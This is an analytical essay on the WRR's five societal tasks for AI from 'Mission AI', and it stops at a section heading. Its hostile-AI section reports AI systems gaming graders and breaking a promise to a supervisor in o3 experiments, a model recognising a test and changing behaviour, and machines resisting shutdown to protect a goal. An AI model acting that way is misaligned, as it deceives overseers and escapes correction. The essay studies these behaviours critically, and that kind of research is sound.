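# Haroon Sheikh's five societal tasks for AI

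## AI as a system technology and the origin of the five tasks

The five societal tasks for AI are a framework for public policy on artificial intelligence. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions, published it in 2021. The council placed AI in the same class as the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer, and asked what societies had to do to absorb each one. From this it derived five tasks: demystification (forming a realistic picture of the technology), contextualisation (getting it to function in practice), engagement (involving the people it affects), regulation (setting rules for it) and positioning (settling how a country relates to others). Haroon Sheikh is the first-named author of the English book on the framework, *Mission AI* (2023),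 written with Prins and Schrijvers. *Mission AI* compares the role of AI in this century to that of electricity in the nineteenth and the combustion engine in the twentieth.

### Who asked for the advice and who wrote it

Sheikh studied philosophy, political science and public administration, worked in the financial sector for over a decade and headed Freedomlab, a think tank in Amsterdam. When the book came out, he was a project coordinator at the WRR and a professor at VU University, where he worked on the governance of global technologies. He shares credit for the five tasks, since six people wrote the Dutch original, *Opgave ai* (roughly, "The AI task"), according to its front matter (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021). Corien Prins, a law professor, chaired the council, and Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated the project. The report went to the government in the name of the full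 council.

The WRR dates from 1972 and has had a statutory basis since 1976. The King appoints its members, who hold university chairs. The council sets its own work programme, but in this case the cabinet had asked for advice. *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI* (2022), oncologie.nu's interview with Prins, reports that thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries wanted to know in 2018 how AI might affect public values such as privacy, safety and equality, and what it would take to embed the technology well in Dutch society. The council replied in November 2021, in a letter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte, that nobody can determine in advance which values AI will affect, or how. It offered the five tasks instead. Much of the case for the framework rests on whether the council was justified in answering a question about effects with a programme of work.

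In the years between, the team interviewed more than 170 outside experts, including regulators, municipal officials, scientists, company representatives and members of civil society organisations. The council also commissioned five working papers. One of them, by Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten of Freedomlab, put AI in historical perspective and supplied many of the examples in the final report.

The 2023 book is a translation adapted for readers abroad, but its content was not updated and predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The opening pages discuss an essay in *The Guardian* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote with a good deal of human help. The authors expect people to go on writing advisory reports like theirs. Their account of what AI systems can do describes 2021. The historical argument goes out of date more slowly. WRR's *Mission AI. The New System Technology*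 (2023), the page announcing the book, commends its recommendations to governments of other countries as well.

### Three criteria and a new name

The council placed AI in a class that comes from economics. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a *general-purpose technology* in 1992, meaning a technology that, unlike a toaster or a lawnmower, has countless uses. They gave three criteria. Such a technology is pervasive, appearing in many sectors, production processes and products. It has great room for technical improvement, so it keeps getting cheaper and more efficient. It also prompts complementary innovations, which are further inventions that build on it and raise productivity across the economy.

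Sheikh and colleagues assess AI against three criteria: pervasiveness, improvement and complementary innovation. For pervasiveness, they point to uses in manufacturing, agriculture, government, entertainment, finance and medicine. For improvement, they cite research milestones and Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. They write that AI is "simply too young" for anyone to demonstrate complementary innovation conclusively, so they rely on forecasts of higher productivity from Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte. These are only predictions, and higher productivity is not the same as new inventions. Yet a page later they conclude that AI satisfies all three criteria, and by the final chapter they no longer mention the reservation. It would have been fairer to say that in 2021 AI clearly met the criteria of pervasiveness and improvement and looked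 likely to meet the one on complementary innovation.

The council used the economists' criteria but not their term, "general-purpose technology". Economists mostly want to measure how these technologies affect growth, which takes very complex models, whereas the council cared about qualitative change in society. Scholars in the field also spend much effort on classification and agree on little. One author finds 28 general-purpose technologies in the literature, the innovation scholar Carlota Perez distinguishes five clusters since the Industrial Revolution, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee speak of two "machine ages". The council did not want to commit to any such scheme, or to start and end dates.

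The term *system technology* is also meant to convey two things that "general-purpose", which draws attention to versatility, does not. First, such a technology consists of many parts that only work together. Electricity needs generators, cables and batteries, and AI needs data and hardware. Second, it changes systems within society through a long process of trial, adaptation and negotiation, which Sheikh and his co-authors call societal embedding.

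The label "system technology" is harder to test than "general-purpose technology". An economist who calls something a general-purpose technology should identify an effect on productivity that others can try to measure. No comparable test exists for a systemic effect on society, and Sheikh and colleagues themselves mention the printing press and the steamship as technologies with narrow uses that changed society radically. In the abstract of their book, they call system technologies "a rare type", but how rare depends on a threshold they prefer not to set.

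### From history to the five tasks

Sheikh's argument starts from the premise that system technologies, which include AI, affect public values in ways nobody foresees. Railways changed the layout of cities because people no longer had to live within walking distance of their work. Engineers installed running water and sewers to prevent disease, which also relieved women of one of the heaviest household chores. Energy-saving bulbs increased electricity consumption because people hung them in gardens and other places they had never lit before. A technology can also change the values by which people judge it, as the car did with privacy and freedom.

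If that is right, any list of the values at stake in AI is provisional. Sheikh and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, put the number of sets of ethical codes and guidelines at more than 300. They think such lists are useful for dealing with current problems, but they worry that people will treat a list as complete and believe AI is under control once they have safeguarded everything on it. But AI in a hospital can affect whatever matters there, including values that nobody associates with AI.

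So the council looked for something more stable than values and found it in the work that societies had done in the past. The authors hold that each earlier system technology confronted society with the same five tasks, which relate to features every society has: a public sphere, businesses, relations between social groups, power structures and foreign relations. They also assume that AI will bring the same tasks.

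WRR's *Summary Mission AI* (2021) calls AI "the combustion engine of the twenty-first century" and repeatedly uses the car as an example. In the early twentieth century, many people expected the car to make cities cleaner, because horse dung fouled the streets and spread disease. The dung did disappear, but the car brought its own pollution. People called the car a "horseless carriage" and so thought of it as a better version of something they knew. Some drove for their health, believing that the thin air at speed was good for the lungs. Nobody at that point could have listed the values that the car would affect.

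The five tasks, on the other hand, are easy to find in its history:

- Early manufacturers raced their cars against each other in public, which made people familiar with the machine and also inflated their expectations (demystification).
- The car depended on steel, dealers, spare parts and above all roads, for which the US Congress passed acts in 1916 and 1921 (contextualisation).
- Market traders, horse riders and pedestrians fought motorists for the street and gradually lost it. In 1970 an activist engineer in the Netherlands struck back with the speed hump (engagement).
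- Rules came one at a time. The Netherlands set its first urban speed limit in 1957 and motorway limits in 1974, made seat belts compulsory in the front in 1975 and for other passengers only in 1992, and required regular roadworthiness tests from 1982 (regulation).
- Swiss, Belgian, German and American inventors all contributed to the engine, but in the 1920s the United States and Canada made nearly 90 per cent of the world's cars, trucks and tractors (positioning).

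Sheikh and his co-authors also argue that rules on seat belts, insurance and driving tests made the car less dangerous and increased people's trust in it, without holding it back.

For each task, the council names a question, the level at which the task operates, and a *transition*, which is the change of approach it asks government to make in the coming years.

| Task | Question | Level | Transition |
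|---|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | AI as a technology | From fiction to facts |
| Contextualisation | How will it work? | An AI system in a particular application | From abstraction to application |
| Engagement | Who should be involved? | The social setting of an AI system | From monologue to dialogue |
| Regulation | What rules are required? | Society as a whole | From reaction to action |
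| Positioning | How do we relate to other countries? | International relations | From nation to network |

The English wording is sometimes sharper or blunter than the Dutch. Prins and colleagues ask for a move from *beeld* to *begrip*, from image to understanding, which is milder than "from fiction to facts" because an image of AI can be partly right. Under regulation they ask for *regie*, or taking charge, which goes further than "action". They also warn against treating the tasks as a sequence, because progress on one affects the others. People who understand AI better, for instance, are better able to engage with it. They call the tasks universal but expect each society to carry them out in its own way, with civil society playing a different part in Germany than in China.

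### How much the precedents can carry

Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that they work with a small number of earlier system technologies, four in all, and draw "pragmatically" on historical sources to identify relevant parallels. Anyone who searches this way will find parallels, but is much less likely to find a technology for which one of the tasks hardly mattered, or a society that neglected a task and did well anyway. A versatile invention that never caught on would not count as a system technology, so all four precedents are successes and cannot show what separates success from failure.

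Much of the evidence in the historical chapter comes from outside the class of system technologies, including margarine, refrigerated warehouses, genetically modified crops, nuclear power, satellites and encryption software. Some of these examples provide the comparison that the four precedents lack. Mobile phones and genetically modified crops arrived at about the same time, and Europeans took up the phones but rejected the crops, which the authors read as a sign of how much public perception matters. However, if margarine makers also had to deal with myths, opposition and rules, the five tasks probably come with any contested new technology. It would then matter less whether AI meets the three criteria, and the tasks would be better supported but less distinctive than the authors suggest.

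They do discuss differences between AI and earlier system technologies. Citizens and workers now have far more say than factory hands did during the Industrial Revolution, markets are more global, and scientists are better organised. These differences mostly change who carries out the tasks, but the tasks remain the same.

Autonomy is a more serious matter, and the authors leave it out when they compare AI with the steam engine and electricity. Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, they point out that much modern technology acts on other technology. An ordinary car's brake acts on a wheel only when a driver presses the pedal, while a self-driving car's control system triggers the brake with no human in between. Autonomy of this sort is part of their definition of AI, and they say it raises questions about human control, responsibility and liability. In the comparison, they instead consider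 whether the technology is tangible, whether research or commerce drove it and how far the state was involved.

How much this weakens the analogy depends on how much autonomy one expects AI to have. The authors' other example, a camera system that photographs a speeding car and triggers a fine, fits the five tasks easily because people have to explain it, make it work, contest it and set rules for it. The precedents are less useful for a system that selects its own means to a goal, since electricity made no decisions and the car took no part in the dispute over the street. The authors regard the fear of AI turning against humanity as a myth, so they can leave the analogy as it is. But none of the five tasks is about controlling the system itself, which matters to a reader who takes that possibility seriously. The authors deal with control mainly under contextualisation, as a question of how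 people and machines interact.

Their general reply to such objections is that they do not assume that history repeats itself or that technology develops deterministically. They look for "general patterns that shed light on the present" and caution against linear extrapolation from the past. This answers the objection about small numbers, since a checklist drawn from experience needs far less evidence than a prediction. But a pattern that may or may not recur only gives a government good reason to look out for the five tasks. It gives much less reason to believe that AI will bring exactly these five, or that they are "critical" to embedding AI successfully, as the final chapter claims. They move between these two claims, but their history supports only the first. The five tasks are therefore plausible candidates, and the case for each has to come from evidence about AI itself.

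## Demystification and the book's view of dangerous AI

Demystification is the task of building a realistic public understanding of AI. It is easier to check against evidence than the other four tasks because Sheikh and colleagues attempt it themselves, explaining what is wrong with each of eight common beliefs that they call myths. Most of their explanations still hold up, but the two that bear on AI safety, about AI equalling humans and about AI turning against them, have aged much worse.

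Sheikh and his co-authors do not expect anyone to eliminate myths about AI permanently, and they doubt that a single realistic vision of it exists. They want to debunk the plainly unrealistic ideas because unfounded fear puts people off a useful technology and ignorance of its limits leads to accidents.

### How myths about AI arise

A system technology has so many uses that people struggle to picture it, and staged demonstrations give them a concrete example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, its Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video of its machines dancing. The audience doesn't see the preparation behind these performances. Engineers had programmed every one of the robots' dance steps. Nearly 95 per cent of the answers in *Jeopardy!* are titles of Wikipedia pages, so Watson could win by searching well,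 without understanding much language.

Sheikh and colleagues also use the GPT-3 essay in *The Guardian* as an example. Human editors assembled it from parts of eight essays the model had generated, and the book quotes a critic who compared this to stitching spam messages together and crediting the spammers with *Hamlet*. Sheikh and colleagues are right about the editing, but readers who concluded that machines would soon write fluent essays unaided were also right, as ChatGPT did so two years later. The book hardly allows for the possibility that a staged demonstration can still be a good guide to what is coming.

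Loaded words also distort how people understand AI. "Learn" and "reason" suggest that a program works the way a person does, "autopilot" suggests full automation where a system only assists, and "AI race" suggests that one country has to win. People also project older fears onto AI. In the spring of 2020 a rumour spread that Covid vaccines would connect people to an AI system, and the idea of an artificial creature that destroys its maker goes back at least to *Frankenstein*.

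### The eight myths

| Subject | Myth | Main objection of Sheikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | AI is neutral | Data, design choices and goals can all carry bias |
| How AI works | AI is more rational than the human mind | People mistake its correlations for causes, and some uses rest on pseudoscience |
| How AI works | AI is a black box | The term covers several different problems, most of which have remedies |
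| Impact of AI | AI will soon equal humans | Success in controlled tests says little about general ability |
| Impact of AI | Malign AI could turn against humans | The fear projects human motives onto machines |
| Digital technology | It should be regulated as little as possible | Rules have often helped a technology to spread |
| Digital technology | There is no alternative to its present form | Public funding and other ideals shaped it in the past |
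| Digital technology | It solves all society's problems | It reduces complex activities to whatever a computer can optimise |

"Myth" is a loose label for the eight claims in this collection. When the authors ask whether the black box is a myth, they answer "not necessarily", because they accept that people cannot follow some of what deep learning systems do. The claim that technology should be regulated as little as possible is a political position, so facts can weaken it but never refute it. Moving "from fiction to facts" therefore works much better for some of the eight than for others.

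Demystification works well for the belief that AI is neutral. COMPAS is an American program designed to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker recommended objective, standardised instruments over subjective judgement alone, but researchers found that COMPAS overestimated the risk for black people and underestimated it for white people. Its 137-point questionnaire asked about poor education, debt, criminal associates and a difficult home, among other things. Sheikh and colleagues, following the data journalist Meredith Broussard, argue that these answers measure poverty. They are *proxies*, stand-ins for something nobody can measure directly. Deleting race or gender from the data does not solve the problem, because an algorithm can infer ethnicity from postcodes and gender from an applicant's choice of words.

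Better data would not settle the matter either, because people disagree about what makes a score fair. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in group B. In each group, a score flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 75 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. By these two measures, it treats the groups alike. It flags 40 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 16 in group B, 4 of them wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, but only 5 per cent of the 80 in group B. No useful score can make all three percentages the same for both groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

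Sheikh and colleagues write that no algorithm can satisfy more than one definition of fairness at once. This overstates the result, since the score in the example satisfies two. It still follows, as they conclude, that somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and that this choice is political. They say outright that AI can be more neutral than people, and they do not infer that courts or employers should avoid it.

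### Will AI soon equal humans?

Sheikh and colleagues were replying to forecasts such as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the full range of intellectual work, in 2029. They drew on two critics of the field, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who describe a gap between expectation and reality. According to Marcus and Davis, people credit machines with human qualities and overlook how much harder it is to build a system that copes with a busy city centre than one that copes with a motorway. People also mistake progress on simple problems for progress on hard ones, which the two critics compare to trying to reach the moon by climbing ever taller trees. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that AGI was far beyond current methods and would require further fundamental breakthroughs. They thought developers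 were much more likely to produce more narrow systems, each good at one kind of task.

They did not dismiss the goal, however. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The book sides with Stuart Russell, who replied that nobody is busy moving humanity to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to build AGI. Russell found it odd to build a train heading for a cliff and then reassure the passengers that it will run out of fuel first.

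That part has aged best, but the claim that all AI is narrow, which was defensible in 2021, is now out of date. A single language model can hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks as an agent. The 2021 account of AI also does not prepare readers for a model that recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour to it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognises a coding exercise as a test of whose wishes it follows, and chooses its programming style accordingly.

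The forecast of more narrow systems was also wrong, since the largest advances came from general models. Developers built these models without a wholly new approach. They trained large neural networks on text, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, and then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and receives a score, as DeepMind had done with the Go program AlphaGo. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads the definition. But the judgement that there is "currently no prospect" of AGI no longer holds, and the next part of the chapter relies on it.

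### The case against hostile AI

Sheikh and colleagues call malign AI perhaps society's greatest fear about the technology, but they consider it a myth. They argue that people project human motives onto machines, such as jealousy, a lust for power and a fear of death. The psychologist Steven Pinker mocks this as a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that being smart is different from wanting something. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, adds that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence. Sheikh and colleagues also argue that the scenario presupposes AGI, which is remote, and that attention to such a speculative threat distracts people from existing ones.

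The book concedes that a machine without any ill will can be dangerous if it is very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food and his family to the wish. *Value alignment*, which means designing AI so that its goals agree with what people want, is meant to prevent such outcomes. The book also uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a highly intelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It may begin by wiping out humanity so that it can turn all available matter into paperclips without resistance.

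### Testing the premises

Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence does not bring a lust for power. Bostrom agrees, and his argument depends on the broader point that intelligence does not imply any particular goal, including a decent one. The danger he describes comes from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

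This argument shows that a system would have a reason to seek power, but it doesn't show that the system will do so. The reason is weak for a system with a small task and a short time horizon, and developers may succeed in training a system to accept correction. Still, the argument removes the reassurance that Sheikh and colleagues take from Pinker, because a machine can have a reason to resist people without any of the feelings he rules out.

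The authors also assume that an AI system has the goals "people have built into it". That was true of chess computers. Developers of language models instead reward some outputs over others and find out afterwards what the model has learned to pursue. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety laboratory Apollo Research and at OpenAI, investigated whether models learn to pursue the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs, instead of what developers intend. Usually nobody can tell from a model's behaviour which one it is pursuing, because the grader rewards what the developers want.

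To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set this was reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran the experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training. With a late version, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy did so 9 per cent of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

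A further experiment by Højmark and colleagues counts against the possibility that later versions are simply more suggestible. They taught the models that two parties preferred different programming styles and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models leaned further towards the grader's preferred style, but the models' preferences changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader.

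These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that the public used. Seeking a grader's approval also differs greatly from seeking control over people. But the results undermine the choice Sheikh and colleagues offer between machines with evil plans and machines that faithfully execute a flawed instruction, because training produced an aim that no developer had asked for. The researchers add that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Their method does not distinguish between these two motives.

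Whether the scenario needs AGI depends on how much harm one has in mind. Taking control of a society would require very broad abilities, but acting against a developer's wishes clearly does not, as the o3 experiments show. Sheikh and colleagues themselves give a simpler example. According to Russell, a social media algorithm built to maximise clicks did so partly by pushing users towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably.

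### Does the fear distract from real harms?

The claim about distraction continued to appear after the 2021 report. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public debate handles risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), the claim is that extreme risks may be real, but researchers have limited resources and should address more urgent harms first.

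Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. In 2024 they ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

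Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. Only one result suggested distraction: in the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. This drop did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

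This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines displace people's other worries. It is weaker evidence about years of such coverage, since participants read only five headlines. Respondents could also rate every risk highly, whereas a ministry or a research funder has to divide a budget. The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi therefore do not refute the Brookings argument, but that argument now needs evidence about budgets and researchers' time. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give campaigners a different reason to talk about nearer harms. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents.

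### Is "myth" the right word?

The paperclip example undercuts the label. In the chapter's version, the machine wipes out humanity because people might get in its way, so an AI does turn against humans, for a strategic reason. The chapter refutes the film version, in which robots resent people, but few researchers who worry about AI hold that view. The chapter first presents Bostrom as someone who speculates about malign AI, then uses his thought experiment to explain what people should worry about instead.

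The chapter is defensible if "malign" is read strictly, as full of ill will. The belief is then a myth, but refuting it does little to help a government judge whether advanced AI could escape human control. A minister who remembers only the list of eight would think that question had been settled. The chapter would have served its purpose better with the King Midas problem as the main point and the killer robots as an aside.

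In his later public appearances, Sheikh seems to have changed his emphasis more than his views. The University of Twente's *Artificial intelligence beyond the hype* (2023) announced a lecture in which he would debunk "hypes and sci-fi scenarios", and it asked how useful the six-month period of reflection was that Elon Musk and others had called for. The organisers chose this wording, but it fits the book. In VU Magazine's *The West will have to run just to keep up*, an interview about two years after the Dutch report, Sheikh said that ChatGPT had made the disruptive impact of AI more evident than ever. He spoke of government control and coordination, and of people who can tell what is real and are not easily fooled. His slides on European technology, *De geopolitiek van digitalisering* (2025), mainly concern Europe's dependence on imported digital infrastructure.

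### Learning, literacy and registers

The council's first recommendation is that government make learning about AI an explicit goal. Sheikh and colleagues see Dutch officials swinging between extremes. Sometimes officials expect technology to solve everything, as in April 2020, when the government held a competition for a coronavirus app and none of the entries met its conditions. At other times they reject algorithms altogether, as some did after the scandals over welfare fraud detection and childcare benefits. Sheikh and colleagues want agencies to start with small projects, evaluate them quickly and scale up what works. Agencies should also hire and train people who understand AI, and secure access to data and algorithms in their contracts with suppliers.

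They also want room for mistakes, so that agencies can experiment without immediately being held politically accountable. This is sensible for software that sorts complaints about litter, but harder to accept where a mistake costs a family its income. The condition that errors must not harm civic values also leaves open who decides which experiments are safe enough.

The second recommendation is to promote public AI literacy, beginning with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms a government uses. Amsterdam already had one that covered parking enforcement, nuisance reports, illegal subletting and crowd monitoring. For each algorithm, citizens could see what data the city had used for training, what officials did with the output and how they dealt with bias. Sheikh and his co-authors expected such registers to be useful only if they started a conversation between the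 people who use the algorithms and the people affected by them. They also asked government to invest in beneficial uses of AI and promote them. This is in tension with demystification, because promoting AI makes a government a less credible judge of exaggerated claims about it.

Parliament had asked for a national register in January 2021, before the council reported, and the government opened one in December 2022. Sheikh said in VU Magazine that the follow-up to the council's advice as a whole was "all progressing way too slowly". Most people now encounter AI through commercial chatbots, and a register cannot help them judge a chatbot's answers because it covers only what public bodies use.

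AI literacy entered European law through Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025. It required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. Even the original article was narrower than what the council had asked for. It covered people who work with AI, while the council wanted everyone to have a basic understanding, with particular attention to citizens who find it hardest to manage on their own.

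## Contextualisation and engagement: making AI work and deciding who has a say

Contextualisation means getting AI to work outside the laboratory. A program that reads scans as well as a specialist in a test may still be useless to a hospital that keeps its old records on paper. Sheikh and colleagues divide an AI system's surroundings into a technical part (other technologies) and a social part (the economy, working methods and users' habits). They argue that adapting all of this takes much longer than people expect, and that government has little control over it because it happens in thousands of separate workplaces.

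### What AI needs around it

AI cannot run without *supporting technologies*, mainly data, chips and networks. In Dutch healthcare, the main problem is data. Hospitals each have their own record systems, which are often incompatible, so researchers at Dutch university hospitals frequently train their algorithms on data from American patients. Populations differ in genes and lifestyle, so an algorithm that works for one may fail for another. France has central medical databases, which is one reason it made healthcare a pillar of its AI strategy. The Dutch problem comes from the way the country organises its hospitals, so a better algorithm would not solve it.

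*Emergent technologies* develop separately and link up with the system technology later. Households already had light from candles and gas lamps, so they adopted electricity slowly until the electric iron and other appliances appeared. For AI, the authors name 5G mobile networks, the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and an internet connection), blockchain and quantum computing as candidates. They say that nobody can predict how these will develop, yet they advise governments to include them in AI strategies. None of the four had much to do with the breakthrough of language models a year later, which supports the authors' point about unpredictability more than their advice to governments.

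*Enveloping* means adapting the surroundings so that a technology works well in them. Cars, for example, work much better on paved roads than on open ground. Floridi, who popularised the term, illustrates it with the Roomba, a round robot vacuum cleaner that cannot reach into corners. Most people would object to building round rooms for it, but he points out that rooms are square partly because bricks are rectangular, so people already adapt their homes to technology. Sheikh and colleagues infer that robots will work in warehouses long before they work in homes, and that AI spreads faster where planners build from scratch, as in China's new cities.

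No government can adapt every sector, so recommendation 3 is that the Dutch government choose a "national AI identity", a set of fields in which the country wants AI to succeed. Government should find out what technical adaptations each field needs. The candidates are sectors in which the Netherlands is already strong, such as horticulture and logistics, and sectors for which the state is responsible, such as healthcare. Government could then use its own purchasing to build demand in the chosen fields.

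General language models have weakened the case for this, since a tomato grower and a family doctor can use the same model. But someone still has to put a hospital's records in order, so a government still has to decide where to spend money on data and the settings in which AI is used.

### Driverless taxis and the roads they needed

The authors' main example of slow contextualisation is the self-driving car. They say Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis near Phoenix, Arizona, always with a human driver on board. This was already out of date in 2021, because Waymo had opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public there in October 2020. The authors expect driverless vehicles to begin on industrial estates and at airports and perhaps move on to motorways, but they consider city centres far more difficult. They discuss separate lanes, chips in traffic lights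 and road signs, and passengers changing to a vehicle with a human driver after the motorway.

Waymo went into the cities instead. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counts 15 American metropolitan areas and 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the regulator's figures in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Motorways caused trouble, and Waymo stopped using them for more than two months, returning only at the end of July.

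The taxis drive on ordinary streets with ordinary traffic lights. Their envelope consists of detailed maps, a service area with fixed limits, and a remote team. Hubbard calculates that this team helped cars in California about four times for every 100 rides between July and September. In Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), the company is starting by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Sheikh and colleagues were right that the cars would need a prepared environment, and they listed digital maps among the requirements, but they overestimated how much of the physical road would have to change.

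Their claim about speed is better supported. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. It took eleven years to offer the public rides without a driver and another six to reach 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo's fleet still makes up less than one in 50,000 of the vehicles on American roads. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom they cite, estimates that a technology needs 30 years to get from the laboratory to a practical product. His estimate is hard to test because it fits if one counts from the self-driving vans that German engineers tested in the 1980s, but not from 2009.

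Waymo has since grown much faster. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week. Abroad, it still has to wait for regulators. It had planned to start a commercial service in London in September 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* that it had no permit by the middle of that month. So far, Waymo seems to prepare for a long time and then grow quickly wherever the authorities allow it.

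### Why the gains from electricity came late

Economists speak of a *productivity paradox* when a technology seems to be everywhere but output per hour of work hardly improves. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how this happened with electricity. Early on, factory owners replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine, so they saved little. The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

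Sheikh and colleagues apply this to AI. Productivity in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, but by only 1.3 per cent between 2005 and 2016, while expectations of AI were rising. Following the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, they consider four explanations: the expectations are false, the statistics miss the gains, a few firms keep the gains to themselves, or the gains are still to come because firms need time to reorganise. They favour the last explanation, which is plausible but would also fit any disappointing figure, since the gains could always be further off. Testing it requires finding out where the delay occurs.

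Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Some steps between writing code and releasing a product evidently sped up less, plausibly reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. A company like this resembles the factory that put a new motor on its old shafts.

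However, downloads did not rise to match either, which suggests users may not want much of the additional software. The gap should narrow as companies reorganise if the delay explanation is right, but it will remain if much of the extra code is worth little.

### Could AI break the pattern?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect embedding to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but products spread only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and safety requirements slow them further in fields such as medicine. They therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades. In a follow-up, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi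 Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor used this to argue against drastic measures, such as restricting who may have powerful models, and in favour of making society more resilient. The WRR instead used it to argue for early government action, because choices made while a technology is young are hard to reverse. The 2026 essay calls for institutional reform, which is closer to the WRR's position.

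The opposing view is that AI could speed up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. No earlier system technology, such as the electric motor, could improve its own design or reorganise the factories that used it. AI agents can already write the software that connects one organisation's records to another's. If AI takes over most AI research, and then much of the work of adapting organisations to it, the forty years that electricity needed are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

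Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Even if research speeds up, a taxi company still needs a permit to operate in London.

This is a good reply for roads and hospitals, but a weaker one for AI companies. They need few permits to use their own models, and their researchers work on computers, in an environment that software can already read. Capabilities could therefore advance very quickly inside a few companies while everyone else adapts no faster than before. Slow embedding would then not be reassuring, because society would have much less time for the same five tasks.

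### The people who work with AI

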